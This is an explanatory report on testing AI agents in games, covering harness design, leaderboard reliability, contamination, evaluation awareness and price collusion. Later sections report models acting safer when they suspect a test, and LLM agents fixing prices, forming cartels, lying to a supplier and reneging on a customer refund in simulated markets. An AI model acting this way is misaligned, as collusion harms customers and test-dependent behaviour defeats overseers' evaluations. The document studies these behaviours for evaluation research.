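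Fatal errors were much less common in Colonel Blotto overall, but they still distorted one agent's win rate. Corleone won 39.9% of its 183 games in the final stage, or about 73, but 71 of the 183 ended with a fatal error by the opponent. That leaves about 2 wins in the 112 games that both sides completed. Another agent in the division, Odyssean, made fatal errors in 77 of its 79 games. The other four agents, including Corleone, played exactly 77 games in which the opponent made a fatal error, so that opponent was probably always Odyssean. Corleone happened to play Odyssean far more often than the others did.

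TrueSkill was less misleading here than the win rate, because beating an opponent that nearly always loses hardly raises a rating. The agent ranked just above Corleone won 48.1% of its games, only slightly more than Corleone, but its rating was 29.8 against Corleone's 17.4. In the open stage, however, some agents inflated their ratings by repeatedly playing weak baseline agents. The organisers reduced this in the final stage by fixing the baselines' ratings and mostly matching submitted agents with each other.

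Ratings from different pools are not comparable. The best Secret Mafia agent in the unlimited division won 82.7% of its games and had a rating of 13.9, but the best small-model agent won 73.1% and had a rating of 27.2. The organisers therefore advise against comparing ratings across divisions.

### No single ability

The organisers conclude that such leaderboards do not measure "a single stable construct across environments". They consider the prisoner's dilemma and Colonel Blotto rankings fairly good evidence of strategic skill. Codenames rankings reflect both skill and the ability to follow the rules. The best small-model agent overall lost 5.8% of its Codenames games by giving an illegal clue, and the runner-up lost 24.6% that way.

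In the prisoner's dilemma, the player with the highest total at the end receives +1 and the others −1, with ties counting as wins. If three agents always cooperate, they all win, but one that defects once at the right moment can finish ahead and turn the others' wins into losses. The top small-model agent won 97.9% of its 195 games, which shows skill at finishing first but is not evidence that it tends to cooperate.

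The organisers suggest that other competitions treat a high rank as a sign of surviving other agents' failures if more than about 30% of games contain errors and the typical failed game ends before half its normal length. These thresholds come from the same four games they are meant to sort, so they need testing on other games.

The organisers also released a fixed set of strong, mostly reliable agents for testing new ones. A new agent plays 198 games against them, with balanced seats in each game, and only its own rating changes. Every new agent therefore faces the same opponents, and far fewer games are won by default. Scores still vary a good deal by chance. The win rate from the 30 Colonel Blotto games, for example, is uncertain by about 18 percentage points in either direction. Developers could also tune an agent to beat the three opponents in that game, which would make its score a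 poor measure of how well it plays against others.

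## What changes when a language model is the player

Many agents in the MindGames competition could not reliably make a legal move. A small neural network trained in an environment rarely has this problem, because it chooses from a fixed list of actions. A language model produces text, which the `step` function can't accept, so the harness has to turn each observation into a prompt and each reply into an action.

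Let o_t be the observation at step t, and m_t whatever the harness has kept from earlier steps. The agent's action is then

a_t = g(M(f(o_t, m_t))),

where f writes the prompt, M is the language model, and g finds an action in its reply. The score belongs to the combination of f, M and g, even if the results table names only the model.

### From the game to the model and back

In an example on the website of Agentick, a set of grid-world games with a Gymnasium interface, an agent has to get through a maze with locked doors. The program describes the agent's position and direction, the walls beside it, and a key two squares to the east. The prompt states the goal and lists six numbered actions: doing nothing, moving in each of four directions, and interacting with an object. The model writes that it needs the key to unlock a door and ends its reply with "ACTION: 4". The program reads the number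 and calls `step(4)`, which moves the agent right.

The designer first has to decide how to show the model the state. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) can draw it as a picture, describe it in sentences, or lay it out as a grid of characters, with # for a wall and G for the goal. Berseth found that small Qwen models scored higher with the grid than with sentences. Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.228 with the grid and 0.181 with sentences. Berseth suggests that a compact grid suits spatial reasoning, but the sentences may also leave out information. In one example, the goal is eight columns to the right and three rows down, but the description places it "to your right (11 steps)". The room is 11 squares wide, so a model that took 11 steps to the right would hit a wall.

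Images don't necessarily help a language model play better. *BALROG* (Paglieri, 2025) found that several models played worse when they received images, and *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that models gained little from them in popular video games. Both papers tested models that are now old.

The harness may also handle part of the game. In Orak's version of Super Mario, the harness extracts the position and size of each obstacle, Mario runs right automatically, and the model chooses only how high to jump. The score therefore depends much less on vision and control than a human player's does.

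Harnesses differ widely in how much history they keep. Agentick's two standard harnesses keep none, so the model chooses every move as if it were the first. Others pass on recent observations, let the model write notes, or save a full record that the model can search.

The prompt may also tell the model to reason before it acts. Agentick's basic prompt ends with an instruction to reply with only the action number. The reasoning version keeps that instruction but also tells the model to think for two to four sentences first, so a model that replied with only the number would lose the benefit of writing out its reasoning.

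In a real-time game, reasoning also takes up playing time. In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow reports that older models tended to treat the strategy game StarCraft: Brood War as turn-based, and their opponents destroyed them while they were thinking. GPT-5.6 Sol won 13 of 18 games at medium reasoning effort and 11 at a much higher setting. The drop fits Swerdlow's explanation, but a difference of two games could easily be luck. GPT-6 Astra won all 18 at the higher setting.

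The program then has to find an action in the model's reply, and it needs a rule for replies that contain no legal action. It can ask again, count the move as a loss, or substitute a default action. A default action can make a model that formats its replies badly look cooperative, as in the MindGames prisoner's dilemma, where the program changed invalid moves to "cooperate".

### Knowledge from training and knowledge from play

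A policy trained from scratch starts with no information about a game. It may need millions of steps to learn that a key opens a door, and what it learns is usually of little use in another game. A language model has been trained on text about keys, doors, bluffing and promises, so it can often make a sensible first move in a game it has never played. But its weights normally stay fixed during a test, so it can improve with practice only by using what the harness retains from earlier play.

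Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether models improve over repeated plays of the tabletop game Earthborne Rangers. The models received the rulebook and a card database, played up to 30 times, and could take notes. Epoch told them to score as highly as possible in the last fifth of the games. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 hardly improved, and all stayed far below the expert human score of 20 out of 21.

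A model can also write a program that plays for it, as the coding agents did in Overcooked. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave models one hour to write a StarCraft bot and let them play practice games and revise the code. GPT-6 Astra wrote the best bots, but they won only 7% of their games against three of the strongest human-written bots. The amount of practice against strong opponents best predicted a model's score, so experience in the environment still seems to matter when a language model writes the policy.

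### Agentick

Agentick tests trained policies and language models on the same tasks. It has 37 tasks at four levels of difficulty, and a generator creates the layouts. In a full evaluation, each agent plays the same 25 layouts of each task at each level, for a total of 3,700 episodes. Berseth reports 108,550 episodes from 31 combinations of agent and settings.

Rewards differ between tasks, so Berseth converts each return to an *oracle-normalised score*:

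ONS = (agent's return − random agent's return) / (oracle's return − random agent's return).

The oracle is a program written for the task, which can look up the position of every object and calculate shortest paths. If a random agent earns 2 points, the oracle 10 and the tested agent 6, the score is (6 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.5. This doesn't mean the agent solved half the episodes. An agent can score above 1, because some oracles are not perfect in tasks that involve chance.

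The table compares four agents. One was trained on pictures of the game with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open language model, appears twice, before and after training on 250,000 examples of the oracle's moves.

| Category (number of tasks) | Qwen3.5-4B, trained on oracle moves | GPT-5 mini | PPO | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation (8) | 0.568 | 0.456 | 0.250 | 0.223 |
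| Planning (9) | 0.557 | 0.334 | 0.402 | 0.313 |
| Reasoning (8) | 0.445 | 0.131 | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Memory (4) | 0.413 | 0.348 | 0.283 | 0.248 |
| Generalisation (3) | 0.350 | 0.437 | 0.163 | 0.327 |
| Multi-agent (5) | 0.348 | 0.150 | 0.432 | 0.134 |
| Overall | 0.447 | 0.309 | 0.287 | 0.228 |

PPO led the multi-agent tasks, which include pushing heavy boxes with partners, herding sheep and escaping from pursuers. GPT-5 mini led the generalisation tasks, where the agent has to infer a rule from examples or cope with a changing maze. Its general knowledge also seems to have helped as tasks became harder. Across all categories, PPO succeeded more often than GPT-5 mini at the easy level (61% compared with 49%) but less often at the hardest (10% compared with 19%).

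PPO's multi-agent score is weaker evidence of teamwork than it appears. The other agents follow scripts, so PPO only had to learn how those scripts behave. The tasks don't test whether it could work with held-out partners that learn or have their own habits.

The conditions were also unequal. PPO had a separate policy for each task and level, 148 in all, each trained for 2 million steps with extra rewards for partial progress. In shorter training runs of 500,000 steps, the overall score was 0.226 with those rewards and 0.074 without them. Each policy also saw the last four pictures, which could show a pursuer's direction. GPT-5 mini saw a single snapshot, had no practice, and could write at most 100 tokens per move. Its low multi-agent score may therefore reflect these conditions more than its understanding of other agents.

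GPT-5 mini's overall lead over PPO is uncertain too. PPO's 95% interval runs from 0.21 to 0.37, which includes GPT-5 mini's score. The overall score weights the six categories equally, so the three generalisation tasks together count as much as the nine planning tasks. If every task counted equally, GPT-5 mini would score 0.301 and PPO 0.295.

When Berseth prompted the Qwen models to reason before acting, their scores rose by a factor of 3 to 10. Qwen3.5-4B went from 0.023 to 0.228, a large factor partly because it started close to the level of random play. After training on the oracle's moves, the same model no longer benefited from the prompt, scoring 0.447 without it and 0.444 with it.

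Because of cost, Berseth tested only small versions of commercial models (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Gemini Flash Lite model). All three failed completely at the hard level of five reasoning tasks, including graph colouring and the puzzle Lights Out. Berseth suggests that prompting alone cannot produce systematic search, but the evidence for this is too weak because the models had no memory and were allowed very little reasoning. Results for small or older models also become outdated quickly. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that within months, leading models went from barely beating the card game to winning more than 90% of the time at its easiest setting.

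### The same model in two harnesses

Leading models are sensitive to the harness as well. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. A level's score depends on how many actions the agent needs (a) compared with a human baseline (h):

score = min((h/a)², 1.15).

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets only a quarter of the full credit.

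ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The other, the provider adapter, uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
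| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing the harness raised the score by 80 percentage points at low effort. More reasoning helped a lot in the standard harness, apart from the unusual result at low effort, but made almost no difference with the adapter. One likely explanation is that the model had to work out again anything it had understood but left out of its notes. The adapter was also cheaper at every level of effort.

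ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, now publishes both scores. The standard harness lets it compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the adapter is closer to how a customer might use the model. The more useful score for predicting how a deployed agent will perform is the one from the harness most like the agent's own.

A new harness can even reverse the ranking of two models. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) moved seven benchmarks for tool-using agents into one shared harness but kept their tasks and success criteria. On retail customer-service tasks, GPT-4o's published score was 61.2% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's was 20.0%, but in the shared harness GPT-4o scored 28.7% and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 55.7%. On database tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 36.7% to 63.3%, and Zhu and colleagues think this was largely because the harness could now read the model's actions.

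These models are old, and part of the change may have other causes. Zhu and colleagues compared their new runs with published scores instead of rerunning the original harnesses, and the companies may have changed the models they served in the meantime. Even so, some scores rose and others fell by more than 30 points, so combining scores from different leaderboards into one ranking of models is risky.

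### NetHack, from 20% to a win

BALROG, which Paglieri and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests language models in six existing game environments. At each step the model receives instructions, a list of valid actions and a description of what it can see, according to Epoch AI's *BALROG*. In the first results, GPT-4o had the highest average score, 32%, according to The Decoder's *AI models stumble in complex game tests, scoring low across the board*.

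NetHack is the longest of the six games. The player explores a dungeon of more than 50 levels and loses everything on dying. Since models rarely get far, BALROG scores them by the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level their character reached, converted into the chance that a human player who got that far would win.

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highest score for any NetHack episode on BALROG's leaderboard is 20.61%. GPT-6 Astra achieved it in the best of five attempts, using a harness that provides the last 16 observations and no tools.

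On 21 September 2026, the same model, GPT-6 Astra, won the whole game in a different harness. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes how the model built this harness itself, including code for tedious tasks and files that served as its memory. It could also consult NetHack's source code. It came close to winning on its first attempt and won on its third, after 37,140 game turns.

One win in three attempts shows that the model can win, but three attempts are too few for a good estimate of how often it would. Anyone who relied on the leaderboard would have badly underestimated what the model could do with better tools. Access to the source code made the game easier, but many deployed agents can also look things up.

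Fox and colleagues tested the effect of memory more carefully. Their harness saves every observation and action in a log, which the model can search with code. They had GPT-5.6 play five episodes of NetHack in a row and repeated this series ten times. The best score in each series averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. The log gave only a modest advantage in the first episode, so most of the benefit seems to have come from experience in earlier episodes. However, all the episodes in a series used the same random seed, so some of what the model learned may have been specific to one dungeon.

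This result is more hopeful than the one from Earthborne Rangers, where taking notes hardly helped. The games and models differ, so the log may not be the only reason for the better result. Still, the Earthborne Rangers result doesn't show that language models can't learn from repeated play.

### Rankings in a changing grid world

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) kept the harness the same and made the environment unreliable. An agent has to collect three key fragments and leave through a door, but it sees only the 5 × 5 block of squares around it, and sometimes sees them incorrectly. Hazards spread, moves fail at random, some tiles have hidden effects, and the program periodically moves the agent to another square. Each model played 50 games on each grid size.

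| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conclude that rankings are unstable, and that a weaker model can win when its strategy suits the conditions. This is plausible, but chance could explain much of the instability. With 50 games per model, the difference between two success rates near 40% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro's 2-point lead on the smallest grid is therefore too small to count as evidence, and its 14-point deficit on the middle grid is weak evidence. GPT-5.2's fall from 48% to 26% and Qwen3's failure are more convincing.

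They also suggest that some models worked out unstated goals, such as finishing quickly. GPT-5 mini had the lowest average step count on every grid. But the averages include only the games a model won, and on the two smaller grids it won fewer than GPT-5.2 and both Gemini models. It may have won the easier games, which take fewer steps. Comparing only the games that every model won would help settle this.

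The success rates also have no estimate of the best achievable score to compare against, like the one Agentick's oracle provides. The agent needs three key fragments, but the default map shows only two, so it usually has to get another from a tile with secret effects, which gives one at most half the time. Even an excellent player might therefore lose some games, so it is hard to judge how bad a 50% success rate is.

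### Games the model has read about

Language models are trained on rulebooks, strategy guides and discussions of many of the games that researchers use. *Contamination* means that test material was in the training data, so a model can score well by recalling it. The model may reproduce the solution to a particular level, apply a good general strategy from the training data, or recognise the kind of problem and draw on what people usually say about it.

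Random layouts, such as Agentick's, prevent a model from recalling a particular maze, but not from knowing how keys and doors work. That knowledge is part of being a capable agent, but it undermines a claim that the agent discovered the rules for itself.

A tester can tell these possibilities apart by changing the names and the rules independently. If a model has memorised a game under its usual name, it should do worse when the apples become units of water and the orchard becomes a reservoir. If it has learned only a habit, it should keep following it after the rules change.

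For example, suppose the apples in the orchard no longer grow back. Two restrained agents or two greedy ones then get 6 apples each over three steps, while a greedy agent paired with a restrained one gets 7 and the restrained one gets 5. The total is always 12, so restraint no longer increases it. A model that still asks for 3 apples may be generous, but it may also be repeating what people usually recommend in stories about shared resources. If a model asked for 3 before the change and 5 after it, it was probably responding to the rules.

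A model may perform worse after a game is renamed even if it has memorised nothing, because the story around a game can affect its choices. Testers should therefore try several new stories. Changing the rules may also lower performance by making the game harder. Training a policy from scratch on each version can help show how much of the drop is due to difficulty.

The evidence on contamination is mixed. GPT-4 once labelled a Stag Hunt a prisoner's dilemma, a mistake that could come from relying on familiar examples. But the programs that newer models wrote for Overcooked also worked in newly designed kitchens. Quesma (2026) found no signs that models already knew the solutions to levels of the puzzle game Baba Is You, even though the game is popular. This is reassuring but doesn't rule out memorisation.

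Another defence against memorisation is to use opponents that adapt. In *Agent Island*, language models cooperate, argue and compete with each other instead of solving fixed tasks, so there is no answer key to memorise. They may still know general advice about alliances and persuasion. Another weakness is that each model's rating depends on which other models are playing.

### Models that recognise a test

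*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In many games, the test is explicit in the prompt. Agentick's prompt, for example, begins by describing the model as an AI agent playing tasks "in the Agentick benchmark". This matters little when testing whether the model can find a key, but much more when testing whether it would deceive a partner, because the model may behave better when it thinks someone is judging it, or worse when it thinks nothing is at stake.

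Early studies examined whether models notice less obvious tests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) summarises two of them. Needham and colleagues (2025) investigated how models distinguish tests from deployment. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise tests of its alignment and often identified their exact purpose.

Researchers can also check a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that leading models mentioned this possibility extremely rarely. It treats this rate as a lower bound because the method, like the one in GT-HarmBench, misses any suspicion that a model doesn't write down.

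The definition of awareness also affects the count. Under the grading instructions in *Value Leakage* (2026), remarks about a "simulated environment" or a "sandbox" count as signs of awareness. That makes sense when the scenario is supposed to look real, but in a grid world such a remark is accurate and doesn't show that the model thinks anyone is judging its character.

A little arithmetic shows why undetected suspicion matters. Let s be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, r_a its rate of bad behaviour in those runs, and r_u its rate in the others. The test then records

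r = s · r_a + (1 − s) · r_u.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs, but suspects a test in 80% of them and never misbehaves in those. It then misbehaves in 0.02/0.2 = 10% of the runs where it doesn't suspect a test. If the tester had detected suspicion in only 10% of runs, the same calculation would give 0.02/0.9, or about 2.2%, which is less than a quarter of the true rate.

This calculation assumes that suspicion is the only relevant difference between the two groups of runs. But a model may be more suspicious when the temptation to misbehave is unusually blatant, and that temptation may also affect its behaviour directly. Researchers therefore need to change the model's awareness while keeping the scenario the same.

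*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that Anthropic adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make the model less likely to remark that it was in a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it. This is good evidence that awareness of being tested can make a model look safer than it is, although the adjustment may also have changed other parts of the model's thinking.

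Changes to the test environment can also affect whether a model suspects it is being tested. *Propensity Inference* (2026) examined whether features such as human oversight or a threat to replace the AI changed how often Claude 4.5 models mentioned a test. Measuring this is useful because a feature's effect on behaviour is easy to misread if the feature also changes suspicion. If a model behaves better after the tester adds oversight, it may respect the oversight, or it may have realised that the situation was artificial.

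A tester could run a similar check on games by removing any mention of a benchmark from a random half of the prompts. This would show whether the mention affects behaviour, but a grid of # signs with a numbered list of moves will still look like a game to the model, however the prompt is worded. A simulated email inbox can look much more like the real thing.

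## Price collusion from simulated markets to real ones

Researchers have studied price collusion among simple learning programs in a simulated market, pricing software at real petrol stations, and language models that run simulated shops and email their rivals. Comparing the results shows which parts of the behaviour persist in more realistic settings.

### The repeated pricing game

Suppose two firms sell similar products. In each round they set their prices at the same time, and then each of 1,000 customers buys one of the products or nothing. Each unit costs a firm 1 to supply. The prices and profits in the table are for the standard market in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), scaled up to 1,000 customers.

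| Prices | Units sold | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| both firms charge 1.47 | 471 each | 223 each |
| both firms charge 1.93 | 365 each | 338 each |
| one charges 1.47, the other 1.93 | 778 and 128 | 368 and 118 |

The *competitive price* is 1.47. If both firms charge it, neither can earn more in that round by changing only its own price. The *monopoly price*, which a single owner of both firms would choose, is 1.93. With only these two prices available, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, except that when the firms cooperate, their customers pay the higher price.

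When the game is repeated, firms can keep the high price without any agreement. A firm that undercuts its rival once gains 30 in profit (368 instead of 338). If the rival responds by charging 1.47 for one round before both return to 1.93, the firm earns 115 less in that round (223 instead of 338). Undercutting therefore pays only if the firm values profit in the next round at less than about 27% of profit now.

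Economists usually reserve the word *collusion* for high prices that firms maintain by punishing price cuts and rewarding a return to the high price. Prices can also be high because a firm hasn't noticed that it would earn more by cutting them.

### Algorithms that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano and colleagues let two copies of a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, Q-learning, set the prices. Each copy could choose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, and remembered only the last round. It kept a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run profit from charging price a after the pair of prices s. With 15 × 15 possible pairs and 15 possible responses, the table had 3,375 entries. After each round, the algorithm updated one of them:

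Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′)].

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new pair of prices, α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ = 0.95 is the discount factor. The algorithm chose its prices at random at first. Over time it did so less and less often, and otherwise chose the price with the highest estimate. It had no information about the market and no instruction to collude, and it couldn't communicate with the other copy.

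The researchers measured the result as a *profit gain*,

Δ = (π̄ − π^N) / (π^M − π^N),

where π̄ is the average profit per firm after learning, π^N the profit at competitive prices and π^M the profit at monopoly prices. In the market above, an average profit of 321 would give (321 − 223)/(338 − 223), or about 85%. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, the gain ranged from 70% to 90%.

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues waited until the algorithms had settled, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other algorithm cut its own price in the next round. In sessions that had settled at 1.78, it cut to about 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the forced cut. Prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven rounds. More than 95% of the forced cuts were unprofitable for the algorithm that made them.

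In tests, algorithms without memory, which can't punish a price cut, ended up close to competitive prices. Punishment could also have little effect on algorithms that gave little weight to future profits, and at a discount factor of δ = 0.35 the profit gain was only 16%. These comparisons are good evidence that most of the price increase depended on punishment. The profit gain shrank with more competitors but was still 64% for three firms and 56% for four.

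### Slow learning and a favourable price range

The algorithms took about 850,000 rounds to learn at typical settings, which would be several years even if prices changed every few minutes. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, argue that this makes the result irrelevant to a real firm. At a discount factor of 0.95, rounds after 165 contribute less than 0.1% of the total discounted profit, and the algorithms choose prices at random in nearly all of the rounds before that.

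The algorithms earn more than competitive profits in those early rounds, but den Boer and colleagues show that this is because of the prices they can choose from. Most of the 15 prices are above the competitive level, so even choosing at random gives an average price of 1.70 and profits about 26% above competitive profits. If the list is centred on the competitive price instead, choosing at random gives profits over a fifth below competitive profits.

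A firm could avoid the slow start by training its algorithm in a simulator before using it. Calvano and colleagues tested part of this idea by pairing trained algorithms with new partners that had also finished training. The profit gain immediately fell from 85% to about 20%, much as self-play agents in Hanabi failed with unfamiliar partners. The algorithms then regained most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Training in advance therefore helps, but an algorithm still has to learn to collude with its new competitors.

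The published version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that the simulated competitors start at the same time with the same algorithm, settings and list of prices. Real firms might need an explicit agreement to do that, and that agreement would itself be evidence of a cartel.

### High prices without collusion

Another objection is that a response that looks like punishment may not be what keeps prices high. Den Boer and colleagues show this with two simple strategies in a version of the market where firms can charge only the competitive or the monopoly price. After firm A is forced to cut its price, both firms charge the low price for one round and then return to the high one, and A loses money overall. But A's strategy never punishes B, so B could earn more by undercutting A in every round, which B's strategy fails to do.

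They also ran 1,000 simulations of this two-price version. Both firms ended up charging the high price about 75% of the time, but only about 43% of the simulations reached a stable pair of strategies with punishment.

With 15 prices, however, Calvano and colleagues could check more directly, by calculating each algorithm's best possible response to its rival. At their main settings, both algorithms were responding optimally in about half of the sessions, and the profit gain in those sessions was still 85%. If neither firm can gain by undercutting such high prices, the rival's reaction must make undercutting unprofitable. In the other sessions the algorithms missed some profit, though usually very little.

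Other economists had meanwhile found that some Q-learning algorithms charged high prices even though they had no memory and so could not have been colluding. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) traced this to how the algorithms explored. They started with unrealistically high estimates for every price and tried a new price whenever the current one earned less than estimated, which sometimes left them stuck on a bad choice. In a market where the product cost 1 and customers would pay up to 2, these algorithms settled on prices well above cost. Memoryless algorithms that explored at random almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost.

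This answers the objection for the original experiment, but it also shows how easily a detail of the code can produce false evidence of collusion. The algorithms in that experiment also learned to punish a rival for *raising* its price, which seems odd if punishment exists to discourage undercutting. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge this puzzle, which remains unresolved.

The simulations show that collusion can arise without instructions or communication. They are poor evidence of how often commercial pricing software would collude, because firms rarely reveal what software they use and may not use Q-learning.

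### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used this to look for an effect on real prices. They had no list of the stations that had bought the software, so they inferred adoption by checking each station for a *structural break*, a sudden and lasting change in the pricing patterns typical of software. Most breaks occurred around the time the software became widely available, which suggests that the method was detecting adoption.

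A station might buy software when its local market is already changing, so comparing adopters with other stations would not be enough. The researchers therefore used adoption by a station's headquarters to predict whether the station itself would adopt. This helps separate the software's effect from local conditions, provided the headquarters' decision affects a station's margins only through the software.

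Margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, rose only at stations that had competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted, according to an earlier version of the paper (2020). MSI (2024), a marketing research institute that hosted a talk by one of the researchers, reports that margins rose 30% in markets of two or three stations where all had adopted.

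The lack of any increase at stations without competitors suggests that the software affected competition. If it had only been better at estimating what drivers would pay, those stations should have benefited too. Where two stations competed, the increase appeared only when both adopted the software, which is what one would expect from the simulations.

The same pattern could have other causes. Two programs might follow a fixed rule, such as matching any price cut within minutes, which removes the benefit of cutting without either program having learned anything. They might also have settled on high prices through poor exploration. It is hard to tell from the price data which cause is at work, and Calvano and colleagues note in their 2023 article that field studies of this kind usually can't identify the mechanism. Nobody could force a station to cut its price at random and watch the response,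 as Calvano and colleagues had done with their algorithms. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the petrol study, write only that adoption may have softened competition.

The study is therefore good evidence that pricing software can raise real prices when all competitors use it, but weaker evidence that the software learned to collude.

### Language models in the same market

A language model needs no training in a particular market, so slow learning is not a problem. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 in nearly the same simulated market as the Q-learning algorithms. Two agents set prices for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent received its costs, the notes it had written in the previous round, and a history of up to 100 rounds with both agents' prices and its own sales and profits. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit,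 with no mention of collusion or of the competitor being a computer program.

The researchers first tested which models could price well without a competitor, and chose GPT-4 because it did best. This makes it less likely that high prices in the main experiment came from an inability to price well.

The experiment compared two prompts, with 21 runs of each. The first told the agent to avoid anything that would undermine profitability. The second pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices under the first were much higher, and profits were close to those of a monopoly. Agents given the first prompt also answered, when asked, that lower prices sell more, so the difference in prices came from what the prompts emphasised rather than from what the agents knew. A shop owner could easily write either prompt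 without realising that it would affect competition.

Fish and colleagues then looked for the cause in the agents' notes. Agents with the first prompt wrote more often about avoiding a price war. To test whether such thoughts affected prices, the researchers returned to rounds 2 to 13 of each run, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the agent choose again. It set substantially higher prices. Inserting thoughts about undercutting led to lower prices.

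Fear of price wars is probably only part of the explanation, since just 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned them. The agents also tended to lower their prices after a competitor did, and this response faded over several rounds. It resembles the punishment that the Q-learning algorithms learned, but the evidence is weaker because the agents chose to cut prices themselves rather than being forced to by the researchers.

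GPT-4 is now a very old model, but an August 2026 revision of the paper reports that the results also hold for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, and when the two firms use different pricing algorithms. The second result matters because real competitors may not get their algorithms from the same supplier.

Collusion can also mean dividing up a market rather than charging high prices for the same product. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents did this when deciding how much of several products to supply.

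### Agents with a private channel

The agents in these experiments could communicate only through their prices or quantities. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) described several multi-agent experiments, including a pricing game that compared agents with and without a private channel. Three to eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit.

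With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In the first round, one agent told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", the same concern that Fish and colleagues had found in GPT-4's notes. A language model can state a reason not to undercut in its first message, presumably because its training data included discussions of price wars, whereas Q-learning algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to develop one.

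Without a communication channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers. Anthropic describes this as collusion too, but matching alone is weak evidence. Customers buy the cheapest of several identical products, so competing sellers would also charge nearly the same price. The gap between the matched prices and the wholesale price would be better evidence, but Anthropic does not report it. Anthropic also does not report how many times it ran the pricing game, so the collusion rate is unknown.

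Anthropic's explanation is that copies of one model tend to act alike. If so, language models may avoid the trouble the Q-learning algorithms had with new partners, because each copy can predict that another will respond as it does, even if the two have never interacted.

The two conditions pose different problems for regulators because antitrust policy typically targets explicit agreements. Agents that negotiate minimum prices leave a written record of an agreement, while agents that only watch each other's prices don't.

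### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

Vending-Bench 2, from the testing company Andon Labs, has an agent run a whole business for a simulated year, whereas agents in pricing games do little except set prices. The agent orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees, and the main score is the average of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In the Arena version, several agents run competing vending machines at the same location.

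In the single-agent version in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 started with $500 and finished with an average of $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro and $3,591 for GPT-5.2. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that the model promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then decided not to pay. In the Arena, it agreed with a competitor to fix the price of bottled water, which rose to $3.

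Later models behaved differently from one release to the next:

- **Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026)** still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models did. Its tester found none of their deceptive or power-seeking behaviour, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It also earned less.
- **Claude Fable 5** was the only model to start price collusion in an Arena test against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* adds that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, and lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer.
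- **Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3** coordinated prices by email in a test published in August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

Price-fixing in the Arena is therefore not limited to Claude models. GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour also shows why a cartel agreement may not hold. Undercutting the others is most profitable once they have committed to a high price (third row of the pricing table). Because agreements can break down this way, counting them alone would overstate how much customers lose.

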